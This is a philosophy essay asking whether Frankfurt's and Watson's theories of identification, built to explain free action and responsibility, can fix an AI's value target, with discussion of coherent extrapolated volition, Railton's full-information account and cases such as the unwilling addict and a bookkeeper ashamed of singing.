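# Whether theories of identification built for moral responsibility can specify an AI's value target

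## What theories of identification explain and what a value target needs

A theory of identification explains which of a person's motives are truly that person's own and which merely occur in them. The American philosophers Harry Frankfurt and Gary Watson developed the best-known versions in the 1970s, largely to explain free action, and other philosophers soon applied them to praise and blame. An AI that acts for people needs a value target, meaning whatever its designers build it to promote or respect. A popular proposal, similar to these theories, is that the target should include only the wishes people stand behind. Using these theories to identify those wishes would save a lot of work, but it is justified only if the attitudes that make an act someone's own are also the ones whose satisfaction is good for that person and the ones a representative should follow.

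A man who hates his drug addiction wants to take the drug, but he also wants to refrain, and he wants the desire to refrain to determine what he does. He takes the drug every time. We can ask three questions about each desire: whether an act done from it is really his own, whether satisfying it is good for him, and whether someone managing his affairs should act on it. Most people would answer no to all three for the craving and yes to all three for the desire to refrain. Because the answers match, the three questions are easy to mistake for one.

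The first question, whether the act belongs to him, is about attributability, the relation between a person and an act that shows what the person is like or stands for. The second, whether satisfying the desire is good for him, is about his interests, meaning his welfare or well-being. The third, what his representative should do, is about authority, the standing of a person's attitude or decision to settle how someone acting for them should act.

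### Three addicts

The man who hates his craving is the "unwilling addict" of Frankfurt's "Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person" (1971), which Watson reprinted in *Free Will* (1982) next to his own "Free Agency" (1975). Frankfurt defines a first-order desire as a desire to do or not do something, and a second-order desire as a desire to have or not have some first-order desire. A person's will is the desire that moves them to act, or would move them if they acted. A second-order volition is a desire that a particular first-order desire be one's will.

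Frankfurt illustrates the difference between a second-order desire and a second-order volition with a physician who treats addicts. The physician thinks he would help them more if he knew what the craving was like, so he wants to want the drug. But he doesn't want to take it, and he might sensibly arrange things so that he can't. He has a second-order desire without the matching volition, and giving him the drug might satisfy nothing he now wants.

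The unwilling addict has a second-order volition because he wants his wish to refrain to be the desire that moves him. On Frankfurt's account, he identifies with that wish and withdraws from the craving by forming this volition. That is why he can meaningfully say that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. A second addict has the same physiology but no second-order volitions. Frankfurt calls such a creature a wanton, and counts all animals with desires and all very young children as wantons. The wanton addict may feel torn, and he may reason cleverly about how to get the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

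A third addict is delighted with his addiction. His craving is as irresistible as the others', but he would try to renew it if it began to fade. Frankfurt holds that this willing addict's will is not free, since the craving would move him whatever he thought of it. But Frankfurt also holds that the addict takes the drug freely, because he wants this craving to move him, and that he may be morally responsible for taking it.

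If Frankfurt is right, the willing addict's drug-taking is his own act. It is much less clear that the drug does him any good, or that a trustee should use his money to buy it. Frankfurt's definition doesn't settle either point, because second-order volitions are preferences about motives and nothing in the definition ties them to the person's good. In a footnote, Frankfurt allows that a person may form them capriciously, without serious thought about what is at stake, and on any basis whatever.

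Watson instead separates valuing from desiring. To value something is to judge it good or worth pursuing, but a person can desire something without judging it so. A mother may have a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath even though she sees nothing good in doing it. Watson distinguishes a person's values by their source in judgements about what is good or worth pursuing, whether or not they are desires about other desires.

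Susan Wolf named this family of theories "deep self" views in 1987. She saw that Frankfurt, Watson and Charles Taylor, who had stressed people's ability to assess and remake their own characters, agreed that responsible agents' acts must be under the control of their wills, and that their wills must be "within the control of their selves in some deeper sense" (quoted in Sider's *Wolf on Freedom*). "Deep self" came to mean the part of a person's psychology that an act must express to be attributable to that person. Philosophers disagree about what it includes. *Demystifying the Deep Self View*, which defends the whole family, lists what the agent values, plans, cares about or endorses as the most popular candidates.

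### What the theories were for

The philosophers Wolf grouped under her label were not quite offering theories of blame, though the label makes it easy to read them that way because she was writing about responsibility.

In his 1971 essay, Frankfurt asks what a person is, and then what free will could be, such that we have reason to want it and reason to deny it to animals. He discusses responsibility late, mainly to loosen its tie to free will by arguing that someone may be responsible for an act even if his will was not free. In 1975, Watson instead wanted to keep the old idea that freedom is the ability to get what one wants. But anyone who does something intentionally was able to do it, so this idea makes every intentional act free, including the kleptomaniac's thefts. Watson avoids this result by letting "what one wants" mean "what one most values". The kleptomaniac then counts as unfree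 because, although he steals intentionally, his own motives stop him from getting what he most values.

Nomy Arpaly, in *Responsibility, Applied Ethics, and Complex Autonomy Theories* (2005), argues that theories of autonomy differ in what they are meant to explain. She says that some philosophers treat "autonomous action" and "action for which we are morally responsible" as nearly the same thing and test their theories against our intuitions about blame, while others, including Frankfurt, do not. Suppose a lecturer wants to be moved by her desire to prepare tomorrow's class, but reads a novel instead. Arpaly thinks she is blameworthy and denies that Frankfurt ever meant to excuse her. His later work equates autonomous action with wholehearted action, but he plainly did not believe that people are responsible only for what they do wholeheartedly. Arpaly reports that Frankfurt told questioners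 at many conferences that his latest theories were not theories of moral responsibility. She reads them as being about inner conflict and the disturbing sense of being acted upon by one's own mind.

A report of conference remarks is second-hand evidence, though it fits the later work as she describes it. The 1971 essay is harder to separate from moral responsibility. In it, Frankfurt says that moral responsibility requires a person to have acted freely, or of his own free will, and that the unwilling addict takes the drug against his will. Together, these claims imply that the unwilling addict is not responsible for taking it, so the early theory has a consequence for blame whatever Frankfurt's purpose was.

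This matters to someone designing an AI partly because a theory of inner conflict can't be dismissed just for getting blame wrong, since it may still be right about something a designer needs. But Arpaly also asks which intuitions these theories are supposed to capture if they are not about blame. People say "I don't have a real job" because they enjoy the work so much that they can hardly believe they are paid for it, because the salary is too low, or because they long for something steadier. They may say "That wasn't really me" for equally varied reasons. If so, the word "own" doesn't guarantee that attributability, interests and authority have a common basis.

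Watson later divided responsibility into attributability and accountability, in "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996). In Levy's summary in *The Good, the Bad and the Blameworthy*, an act is attributable to someone if it expresses who she is and where she stands on questions of value. She is accountable for it if others may fairly sanction her for it. Watson calls the attributability side "aretaic", from the Greek for excellence, because it invites judgements of virtue and vice. Such judgements are about the individual "as an adopter of ends", a phrase of his quoted on the blog The Fourth Heaven (2008). If a gifted composer gives up an opera halfway through because she would rather be comfortable, that shows something about her, and a friend might think less of her for it, but nobody is entitled to punish her.

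A value target can do without the accountability part of responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* suggests that philosophers have focused on blame more than praise partly because they often take blameworthiness to involve liability to sanction. An AI can't work out what to do for a person tomorrow from whether a sanction would be fair, but it might from what the person stands for. Watson thought something similar. *Mind Your Own Business* defends his remark that responsibility bears on "what it is to lead a life", and adds that reflective people have an interest in lives that are rich, rewarding and expressive of their values. If that is right, acting from one's own attitudes is part of living well, but only part, since a life can express someone's values perfectly and still be poor and unrewarding.

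### What a value target has to supply

Norbert Wiener wrote in 1960 that we had better be sure that the purpose we put into a machine is "the purpose which we really desire". Iason Gabriel quotes this line in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) and shows that it leaves open what an AI should follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, ideal preferences, interests or values. These can conflict, as King Midas's instructions conflicted with his interests. Gabriel asks whether the machine should do what I intend or what is good for me, and what it should do if I am misinformed, reason badly or try to harm myself. A theory of identification looks useful for explaining what we "really" desire. But to specify a value target, it would have to provide several things that a theory of free action can leave out.

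A value target would need to describe what the AI is to bring about. A second-order volition is awkward to use for this because it concerns a person's motives. Suppose an AI locks away the unwilling addict's drugs. He stays clean, which satisfies his first-order desire to refrain. But his second-order volition is not satisfied, because he wanted that desire to be what kept him off the drug, and the lock did so instead. To satisfy the volition, the AI would have to change the balance of his motives, which is far more intrusive. Instructing an AI to satisfy the desires he endorses is therefore different from instructing it to satisfy the endorsements themselves.

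A target also needs weights. In the standard model of decision, which Watson uses to contrast Hume's conception of reason with Plato's, the expected value of an action *a* is

V(*a*) = Σ p(*s* | *a*) · v(*s*),

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes *s*, p(*s* | *a*) is the probability of *s* if the agent does *a*, and v(*s*) is how good *s* is. On Hume's conception, as Watson presents it, reason only works out the probabilities and the expected values; on Plato's it also settles v. To decide whether a past act was someone's own, it may be enough to know that its motive belongs to the privileged group. An AI that must divide a man's week between his children and his book, both of which he wholeheartedly cares about, needs values for v. Frankfurt himself notes that saying someone wants a thing leaves open how strongly they want it. Watson's theory gets closer, since on his account a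 person's values rank the alternatives by worth.

A value target must also give guidance in situations the person has never considered. *Demystifying the Deep Self View* counts it as a merit of deep self theories that they look only at the mental states that actually led to an act, without having to consider what the agent would have done in other circumstances. This is convenient for judging past acts, but an AI acting for someone has no finished act to inspect, and often the person has no attitude on the matter yet. To address this need, AI alignment researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) in 2004. Under CEV, an AI should act on what people would together want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were. Frankfurt's theory seems relevant to CEV because the wish to be a different sort of person resembles a second-order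 desire.

Finally, the AI needs a reason to defer. The fact that an attitude is truly mine explains why you may judge me by it, but doesn't yet explain why you should help me act on it. Gabriel makes the related point that an AI cannot become ethical just by learning from people's existing choices, because people can be mistaken. A reason to defer could be that it benefits the person, or that the person has a right to decide, even badly.

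Medicine has long dealt with this problem without relying on identification. According to a psychiatric field guide that Arpaly cites, a patient competent to make medical decisions must be able to understand the relevant facts, appreciate how they bear on her own situation, reason to a choice and communicate it. The guide does not mention higher-order desires or wholeheartedness. Unwilling addicts often meet these criteria and may then refuse treatment. This deference is narrow, since a doctor who must accept a refusal need not provide whatever the patient requests, whereas an AI acting for someone will mostly be taking actions, not just refraining from them.

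### The unity claim and the separation claim

With the roles apart, the disagreement can take an exact form. For any person, consider three sets of that person's attitudes:

- **A** contains the attitudes that make an act attributable to the person when the act expresses them.
- **I** contains the attitudes whose satisfaction is good for the person in itself.
- **T** contains the attitudes that should direct an AI acting for the person, so far as that person alone is concerned.

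Two of these definitions contain qualifications that matter. "In itself" excludes the value of satisfying a desire merely for relief. Watson remarks that an unsatisfied desire can cause suffering, which gives the person a reason to get rid of it, but tranquillisers or cold showers might work as well as satisfying it. A craving therefore does not belong in I just because it hurts. "So far as that person alone is concerned" sets aside the claims of others. A man who wholeheartedly wants to ruin his rival has that desire in A, and an AI should obviously not help him. If that were enough to settle whether theories of identification can specify a value target, the question would be trivial, so the rival's protection has to come from constraints outside T.

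The unity claim is that one kind of attitude fixes all three roles, so that A = I = T for every possible person. The separation claim is that at least two of the roles depend on different attitudes, or on something other than an attitude. For instance, if welfare consisted only in pleasure, satisfying an attitude would never be good in itself, so the set I would be empty but A would not.

The philosopher Chandra Sripada comes close to holding the unity claim. According to *Demystifying the Deep Self View*, he takes deep selves to help explain responsibility, reasons for action, happiness and weakness of will, among other things. According to the same paper, a deep self theorist need not be this ambitious and can mean by "deep" only that some attitudes are the source of others, as caring about one's family is the source of wanting to drive one's daughter to football practice.

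*Demystifying the Deep Self View* discusses a case of Arpaly's that challenges the unity claim. Lynn discovers that she is a lesbian, but she would much rather not be, and she does not want her desires for women to move her. A kind professor would tell her to accept herself, while a reader of Frankfurt might tell her that the desires are not truly hers. The paper replies that a deep self view need only claim that Lynn would not be a fit candidate for praise or blame if she acted on those desires without in some sense valuing, endorsing, planning or caring about doing so. It can still be true that she ought to embrace them as an authentic part of who she is. This reply is a good defence of deep self views as theories of responsibility, but it implies that the sets can differ, because Lynn's desires lie outside A and very plausibly inside I.

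A defender of unity can answer that Lynn would endorse her desires if she knew more and felt less shame, and that this informed endorsement is what counts. That may be right, but whether what she did last night is attributable to her depends on what she endorses now. If the AI should follow what she would endorse later, T moves closer to I and away from A.

A weaker relation than identity between T and A might still be useful. If T ⊆ A, identification is a filter, and the AI should act only on attitudes that are the person's own. If A ⊆ T, identification is a licence, and the AI should serve every attitude the person identifies with. The filter fails if the AI ought to serve even one disowned attitude, and Lynn's may be one. The licence fails if there is even one endorsed attitude that the AI ought not to serve, and the obvious candidate is the willing addict's love of his craving. Someone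 could accept either counterexample and reject the other.

A still weaker claim is that membership of one set is good evidence of membership of another. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person has 100 attitudes. She endorses 60, of which 54 belong in T. Of the 40 she does not endorse, 8 belong in T. Learning that she endorses an attitude raises the probability that it belongs in T from 62% to 90%. Neither set contains the other, but endorsement is still very useful evidence. How useful it would be in practice depends on how the exceptions are distributed. If they cluster among people who learned to be ashamed of harmless desires, an AI that relied on endorsement would go wrong mostly for those people, and this would not show in a good average.

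## The view that higher-order endorsement can set the target

The case for basing a value target on higher-order endorsement, which covers both second-order desires and second-order volitions, starts from complaints like the unwilling addict's. If someone buys him his drug, he gets something he wants, but he can fairly complain that he never wanted to want it. A helper who served only the desires people endorse would avoid this complaint. The helper would also not need a theory of what is good for people, because each person would supply the standard for sorting their own desires.

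Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) includes a standard of this kind, the condition that we "were more the people we wished we were". Yudkowsky (2004) includes it in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* because everyone has parts of themselves that they would change if they could, so we may want things that we don't want to want. CEV is a proposal about humanity as a whole, but according to the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* page, people often use the name for what an idealised version of one person would want. The same page reports that Yudkowsky considered the 2004 essay obsolete almost immediately. He kept the idea, though, and wrote another account of it in 2016.

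### Fred's decision to kill Steve

Yudkowsky introduces "volition" with the example of a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to have box B, since he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

Fred's attitude to a man called Steve is more complicated. In one version of the story, Fred has a deeply repressed desire to murder Steve but consciously believes that murder is wrong. Yudkowsky denies that killing Steve would be helping Fred. In a second version, Fred has decided to kill Steve, and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people and needs to be stopped. Yudkowsky imagines that we could look inside Fred's mind, and he excludes the decision from Fred's volition in five steps:

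1. We find that Fred believes hatred is never an appropriate reason to kill.
2. We find that he hopes to grow into a celestial being of pure energy who won't hate anyone.
3. We extrapolate this hope and predict that it will deepen over the years, even after Fred realises that celestial beings are a myth.
4. We look at the history of the decision and discover that Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, and that the rest is rationalisation.
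5. We work out what Fred would think if his hatred diminished, and find that he would repudiate the desire and be horrified at his earlier self.

Yudkowsky adds that he would refuse to murder Steve in any case. He asks only whether the murder would help Fred, so his conclusion is about T, the set of attitudes that should direct an AI as far as Fred alone is concerned.

The fifth step would prove too much by itself. Suppose Fred has also decided to pay his daughter's school fees because he loves her. If his love diminished, he might repudiate that decision too, but this is no reason to leave the fees unpaid. The two decisions differ because Fred wants to be free of hatred and doesn't want to love his daughter less. The AI can tell from his higher-order wish which changes in him would be improvements. I think this is the best argument for including such wishes in a value target, because an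 AI that ignored them would need its own list of good and bad emotions.

However, Fred's story doesn't show that the higher-order wish is enough, because his other attitudes agree with it. He already believes that hatred is a bad reason to kill, so he might drop the plan as soon as he learned his real motive, whatever kind of person he hoped to become. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and thinks he wants this out of goodness. If he saw a printout of his emotions, he would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and learning this would be enough to change his mind, even without a wish to become a better person.

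Yudkowsky calls the exclusion of Fred's decision a "medium-distance" extrapolation. Distance measures how hard it would be to explain an extrapolated volition to the person as they are now, and how firm the steps leading to it were. At short distance, the person would readily agree once it was explained, as Fred would about the diamond. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before it seemed obvious in retrospect. A long-distance volition would be incomprehensible to them. Yudkowsky thinks human friends should stop at short distance, so excluding Fred's decision goes further than he would let a friend go. But he suspects that if people routinely modified their own minds, we would think of Fred's later regret much as we think of his regret about the box.

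CEV also includes a separate test, in which Yudkowsky wants an AI to count only the desires that a person would want it to count. Before the AI works out what Fred's volition favours, it must check whether Fred wants each desire included in his volition. He presumably doesn't want his hatred of Steve included.

This is a different question from whether Fred wants the desire to move him. A man on a diet may not want his love of cake to move him when he shops, but may still want his wife to consider it when she plans his birthday. Another man may want his love for his son to move him to write letters, but not want an assistant to write them for him. The inclusion test looks better suited to authority than a second-order volition, since it concerns what someone else should do on the person's behalf. But it creates a problem for the unity claim. If second-order volitions determine which acts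 are attributable to a person, and wishes about inclusion determine what an AI should do, A and T can differ even though both depend on higher-order endorsement.

CEV resembles Frankfurt's theory in structure, but this does not show that Frankfurt influenced Yudkowsky. *Stanovich on CEV*, a forum post, compares CEV with the psychologist Keith Stanovich's discussion of Frankfurt's wantons, but it was written after CEV and is not evidence of where Yudkowsky got the idea. An important difference is that Frankfurt is concerned with the second-order volitions a person has now, whereas Yudkowsky is also concerned with those they would have if they knew more.

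### From wanting to want to a person's good

The unity claim is true only if higher-order endorsement also picks out what is good for a person. Two philosophers proposed ways to connect the two in the 1980s.

In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis treats valuing something as desiring to desire it, and proposes that values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. If he is right about both, the higher-order desires we would have under those conditions determine what is valuable. But Lewis is defining values in general, and many valuable things don't benefit the person who values them. A woman may desire to desire the survival of a forest she will never see, and its survival could be a value without making her life any better.

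Peter Railton's account is about what is good for a particular person. In "Moral Realism" (1986), he imagines A+, a version of a person A who has full and vivid knowledge of himself and his circumstances and reasons perfectly about means to ends. He then asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were to find himself in A's position. Loeb (1995) quotes a similar formula from Railton, which says that a person's good is "what he would want himself to want, or to pursue", if he were fully informed and free of errors in reasoning.

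Railton doesn't simply ask what A+ wants, because A+ already knows everything. He presumably doesn't want any more information for himself, but he may well want A to want some.

Railton describes Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed counterpart, knows this. He also knows how distasteful Lonnie would find clear liquids and how quickly they would help, so he might want Lonnie to want them. Railton concludes that Lonnie has an objective interest in drinking clear liquids. He adds that the views of a person's fully informed counterpart would rank that person's possible interests from better to worse. Such a ranking is useful for a value target because it is a step towards the weights that second-order volitions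 don't supply.

The strongest version of the unity claim can assign all three roles to the desires that a person's informed self would want that person to have. The unwilling addict's informed self would want him to want to refrain. The desire to refrain is a good candidate for being his own, satisfying it would be good for him, and an AI should act on it.

But Railton thinks clear liquids are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, his tastes, his circumstances and the effects of various drinks. Those facts are also why Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to want clear liquids. Railton says explicitly that the objective interest explains the informed wish, and not the other way round. On his account, then, informed endorsement indicates a person's interests without creating them, and an AI that knew the relevant facts could skip the endorsement. This is a problem for the unity claim, which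 says that an attitude fixes a person's interests. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, doubts that the account can achieve all its goals, one of which is to base a person's good on natural facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion.

Railton also gives A+ better information without giving him better ends. In a footnote, he accepts that some people may have objective interests in things the rest of us find repulsive, and he would rather call such things morally bad than deny that they could be good for anyone. If Fred had no wish to be free of hatred and didn't believe that hatred is a bad reason to kill, his informed self might still want him to want Steve dead. Yudkowsky's clause about the people we wish we were would not help, because this Fred doesn't wish to be any different. Both accounts can correct a person only through facts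 and through attitudes that the person has or would come to have.

### The regress and Frankfurt's replies

All of this assumes that a desire about a desire has a standing that other desires lack. Watson denies this, writing that second-order volitions are "simply desires", so adding them to a conflict only increases the number of contenders. A person may not care which of their second-order desires wins, and would then be a wanton one level up.

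An AI that weighs the unwilling addict's desires by their strength can get the wrong answer. Suppose his craving has strength 5, his wish to refrain has strength 3, and his desire that this wish should win has strength 1. Even if the AI adds up the two that favour refraining, the craving wins by 5 to 4. To avoid this, the AI would have to let the second-order volition overrule the craving however strong the craving is, and that rule needs a justification. The fact that the volition is about another desire isn't enough to justify it. Someone may idly wish that she liked olives, but nobody would conclude that they should serve her olives from then on.

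A regress starts if we say that the second-order volition is the person's own because they endorse it too. Suppose that a desire is truly someone's own only if they have a higher-order desire that supports it and is also truly their own. Then every such desire requires another above it, without end. Since nobody has infinitely many levels of desire, nobody would have any desires that are truly their own. To avoid this result, Frankfurt needs something other than a further desire to make a desire someone's own.

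Peeters explains in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction* that Frankfurt tried several new ideas, including decisive commitment, wholeheartedness and satisfaction. He had already used decisive commitment in 1971, when he wrote that a person who identifies decisively with a desire leaves no room for further questions at higher levels. Watson found this arbitrary. If "decisive" just means that the person won't go up another level, that doesn't explain what is special about the level where they stopped. And if the commitment is what establishes identification, the person could commit directly to a course of action, and the second-order desire would be unnecessary.

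Frankfurt defended decisive commitment in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) by comparing it to checking arithmetic. Someone who adds up a column of figures could check the total forever, but they may reasonably stop once they are confident that further checks would give the same answer. Similarly, a person can commit to a desire once they are confident that further reflection would not change their mind. The commitment then covers all the higher levels of desire without the person having to consider each one.

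This is a good answer to the charge of arbitrariness, but the comparison also shows that commitment to an answer doesn't make it correct. If the woman stops at the wrong total, her confidence still makes it her answer, and a teacher may mark her down for it. But an accountant filing her taxes should not use it, because whether it is right depends only on the figures. Explaining why a desire is someone's own might likewise leave open whether anyone else has a reason to help satisfy it.

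Arithmetic is also a poor model for some inner conflicts, because a person can be sure they have reached their final view about a craving and still feel torn when the craving persists. In his later work, Frankfurt placed more weight on wholeheartedness, which is roughly the absence of conflict among a person's higher-order desires. Greenspan reads wholeheartedness as a way of stopping the regress, and her own experience of smoking illustrates how little it requires of lower-order desires. When she smoked, she would have been content to quit and still have the desire. On her reading, Frankfurt would have granted her free will if she had managed this, because he requires only a clear higher-order commitment and success in resisting the desire to smoke.

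In his 1992 lecture "The Faintest Passion", Frankfurt instead argues that a person identifies with a desire if they are satisfied with it, meaning that, after reflecting on their own condition, they have no tendency to try to change it. Satisfaction is not another desire or decision that the person would need to endorse, so it seems to stop the regress. In *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, James Stacey Taylor objects that this analysis fails because it still depends on people's attitudes towards their own desires, and he proposes replacing it with an objective test.

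But suppose that being satisfied with a desire does make it someone's own. An AI would then have a reason not to interfere with that person's motives, since the person is content with them. It doesn't follow that the AI has a reason to bring about what the person desires. The willing addict is fully satisfied with his craving, and we can respect this by leaving the craving alone, without buying him drugs.

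Satisfaction is also an unreliable guide to a person's interests. Feldman and Hazlett's *In Defense of Ambivalence* argues that ambivalence sometimes contributes to a person's well-being. A new father torn between his work and his child may have a better life than if he wholeheartedly embraced one and stopped feeling the pull of the other. If so, an AI that served only his wholehearted desires would ignore other desires that are good for him to satisfy.

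A defender of Frankfurt can reply that his theory was never meant to do this. *The Passivity of Self-Satisfaction* suggests that critics who complain about a lack of normative foundations often miss his aim, which was to explain how people can avoid being passive in how they care about things. In a passage that T. M. Scanlon quotes, Frankfurt compares some events in a person's mind to bodily movements whose cause lies outside the person. Such events belong to the person's history, but we should not attribute them to the person. Decisive commitment and satisfaction may both be good ways to distinguish activity from passivity, but a person can be fully active in pursuing something that is bad for them.

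An extra premise could close the gap, such as that people benefit when they get what they actively want, or that they have a right to decide for themselves. Either would give an AI a reason to help, but the reason would come from the premise, and identification would only determine which desires it applied to. Frankfurt's later changes also make the second premise harder to use. Enríquez (2017), in *Harry Frankfurt on Identification and Identity*, describes how Frankfurt moved from acts that a person can control immediately, such as identifying with a desire, to "volitional necessities" that are much less open to control. A necessity that a person finds in themselves is much less like an instruction than a decision is, so it is a less natural thing for a representative to defer to.

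The addict's complaint at the start gives an AI a reason not to act on desires that a person rejects, so it may support using endorsement as a filter. It doesn't show that the AI should promote every desire that the person endorses.

### An endorsement that comes from shame

Even filtering desires by higher-order endorsement can go wrong. Marta is a bookkeeper who sings in a dance band two evenings a week and loves it. Her sisters think it is undignified at her age, and she is ashamed of how much she enjoys it. She also has a weak desire to study for a tax exam, which her family would respect. She wants this desire to move her and wishes she had no desire to sing. She asks an AI to manage her free evenings and her savings.

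Marta's desire to take the exam passes each of Frankfurt's tests. She has a second-order volition in its favour. Her commitment is decisive, because she has thought about it for years and is confident that more thought would not change her mind. She is also satisfied with it, because she has no inclination to revise her view of what she should want. If she takes the exam, the act is attributable to her and shows that she puts respectability first. On Lewis's account of valuing, she values taking the exam and does not value singing. An AI that used her endorsements as a filter would cancel the rehearsals and pay for the course.

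It is hard to believe that this would be good for her. The obvious fix is to ask, as Railton and Yudkowsky both would, what she would endorse if she knew more. A fully informed Marta might see that she wants to stop singing only because she fears her sisters' scorn, and that they think about her far less than she imagines. She might then want her actual self to sing.

In CEV, however, the result could depend on the order in which the AI makes the changes. Suppose it first works out what Marta would think with full information. She no longer wishes to be rid of her desire to sing, so the AI never removes that desire. Now suppose the AI starts by making her more the person she wishes she were, so that she doesn't want to sing. If she then learns where her old wish to lose the desire came from, she may find it sad, but she no longer has a desire to sing that the information could vindicate.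 Railton faces a similar difficulty, because one of his suggestions for making the views of A+ definite assumes that the order in which a person's beliefs change doesn't matter in the end. He admits that this is a big "if".

Yudkowsky's inclusion test has the same problem. If the AI asks Marta today whether she wants it to count her desire to sing, she will say no. If it asks an informed Marta, she may say yes. Yudkowsky probably has the informed answer in mind, since he says we may want things we wouldn't want to want if we knew more. But he also says the question of inclusion comes before the question of what the person's volition favours, so the AI would need another way to decide how much information to give Marta before asking her.

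He does want the AI to leave options open when the result of extrapolation is very unpredictable. He calls this unpredictability "spread". For Marta, this might mean paying for neither the course nor a tour with the band. That is sensible if she can still spend the money on either one later, but if the course starts in September, waiting until October means she misses it.

More information might also fail to change Marta's mind, because shame need not rest on a factual mistake. A fully informed Marta could know what her sisters think and how happy singing makes her, and still want her actual self to be respectable. Railton would then have to say that respectability is part of her good. He could defend this as taking her seriously as she is, and it would be presumptuous to assume that everyone's shame would disappear if they knew enough.

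Marta has a colleague who also prefers the exam to singing, with equal confidence and satisfaction. The colleague thinks that tax law is worth understanding, and she would study it even if nobody found out that she had passed. Marta sees nothing good in the exam except that her sisters would stop laughing at her. An AI has a much better reason to pay for the colleague's course than for Marta's, but Frankfurt's tests give the same result for both women, because he puts no restriction on why a person endorses a desire. Watson would treat them differently. He thinks that people usually begin by asking which course of action is most worth pursuing, and that their second-order volitions follow from the answer. The colleague's volition follows from such a judgement, but Marta has hers without judging that the exam is most worth pursuing.

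## The view that a person's values can set the target

Marta and her colleague both want to pass the tax exam, but only the colleague thinks the subject is worth knowing, and the desire alone doesn't show this difference. Watson distinguishes values from other wants by their source, and he illustrates the point with eating. A man's desire to eat may come from hunger, from wanting to be well nourished, from the pleasure of eating, or from all three at once. If Watson is right about values, an AI could act on the wants that come from people's judgements of what is worth pursuing, without asking what they want to want.

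### Watson's two systems

In "Free Agency" (1975), Watson describes two systems in a person's psychology. The valuational system consists of the considerations that, combined with the person's factual beliefs and probability estimates, produce judgements about what to do, all things considered. The motivational system consists of the considerations that move the person to act. The systems overlap a good deal because valuing something involves wanting it. If someone never felt any inclination to act on a value, we would doubt that they held it. But the systems can also diverge, because hunger, fear and anger can move people regardless of what they judge they should do.

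Watson describes people who want to do something without valuing it at all. One is the mother with the urge to drown her child, and another is a squash player who is losing badly and wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet. Watson denies that they see some good in the act, such as quiet or revenge, that other considerations outweigh. On his account, when the mother weighs up what to do, she gives drowning the child no positive value, not even a small one that her love for the child outweighs.

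In more ordinary cases, people value what they want but want it out of proportion to its worth. Someone may think a third glass of wine is worth having but a clear head tomorrow is worth much more, and still pour the wine.

A divergence can also last for years. Watson compares two men who abstain from sex. One has decided that a celibate life would be the most fulfilling for him. He considered the value of sex in deciding, so he accepts that he is giving something up. The other thinks his sexual inclinations are the work of the devil, so he believes he loses nothing by abstaining. An AI that knew only how the two men behave, or even which desires they want to act on, could easily miss this difference. The difference would matter if the first man's circumstances changed, since he already sees a reason to have sex.

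Wants that come from upbringing, like appetites and passions, can persist without a person's approval. A woman may be averse to divorce because of how she was raised, even though she sees no justification for staying in her marriage. She may say that divorce is wicked and feel guilty for considering it. Watson still doesn't count this aversion among her values, because it rests on habit rather than her current judgement.

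Watson finds it hard to say in general what valuing is, but he suggests that a person's values are the principles and ends that they would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving themselves, as defining a good, fulfilling and defensible life. The cool moment matters because a desire can make someone think its object is worthwhile for only as long as the desire lasts. Watson admits it is something of a fiction that most people have a coherent plan of life they could articulate, but he thinks everyone has some long-term aims and some principles they would defend.

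### From judgements of worth to a target

A valuational system ranks a person's possible actions and their possible outcomes, so it gives an AI more information than a second-order volition does. It also separates the person's values from their beliefs, so an AI could correct a mistaken belief without changing the values.

Omar, for example, is deciding whether to move his bakery across town to be near his parents. On his own scale of worth, moving successfully has a value of 100, moving and losing the business has a value of 0, and staying where he is has a value of 60. He thinks the move has an even chance of success, so its expected value is

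0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50,

and he judges that he should stay. But suppose the AI has better information about rents and customers, and the chance of success is really 80%. The expected value of moving is then 80, and Omar's values favour the move. The AI can work this out without imagining a wiser or kinder Omar.

The example also shows that "acting on Omar's values" is ambiguous. He judges, all things considered, that he should stay, but the considerations behind that judgement, combined with the right facts, favour moving. A helper who can talk to him would tell him about the rents and let him reconsider. An AI that has to act before it can reach him needs to know whether to follow his judgement or the considerations behind it. Watson didn't need to settle this, because he was explaining when an agent's own motives obstruct what the agent judges best.

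The AI should still take appetites into account. Watson points out that we value some activities only because we have appetites for them. Most of us value eating partly because food appeals to us when we are hungry, and we would feel uneasy about a future in which tasteless capsules fed us and nobody was ever hungry. We think people who lost their appetite for food would lose something valuable. So an AI that served our values would care about our enjoyment of food as well as our nutrition.

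Watson's account also gives a person's values special standing without the regress of higher-order desires. People can reject any one of their values, but only from the standpoint of others they keep. If they rejected all of them at once, they would have no standpoint from which to judge anything. This is a good reason to think that a person's values are their own, but it is less clear that it is a reason to think those values are good for them.

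The man who blames the devil for his sexual inclinations is a hard case for this view. His judgement is sincere, and he may well still hold it in a cool moment. An AI that acted only on his values would give his sexuality no weight, and if he asked for help in suppressing it, his values would give the AI no reason to hesitate. Watson's account also helps less with Marta's case than it first seems to. It explains why an AI shouldn't pay for the exam merely because she endorses her desire to take it. But if she sincerely judges that a woman of her age shouldn't sing in a dance band, then singing isn't among her values either, and the AI would have no reason to book a rehearsal room.

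### Well-being as the realisation of values

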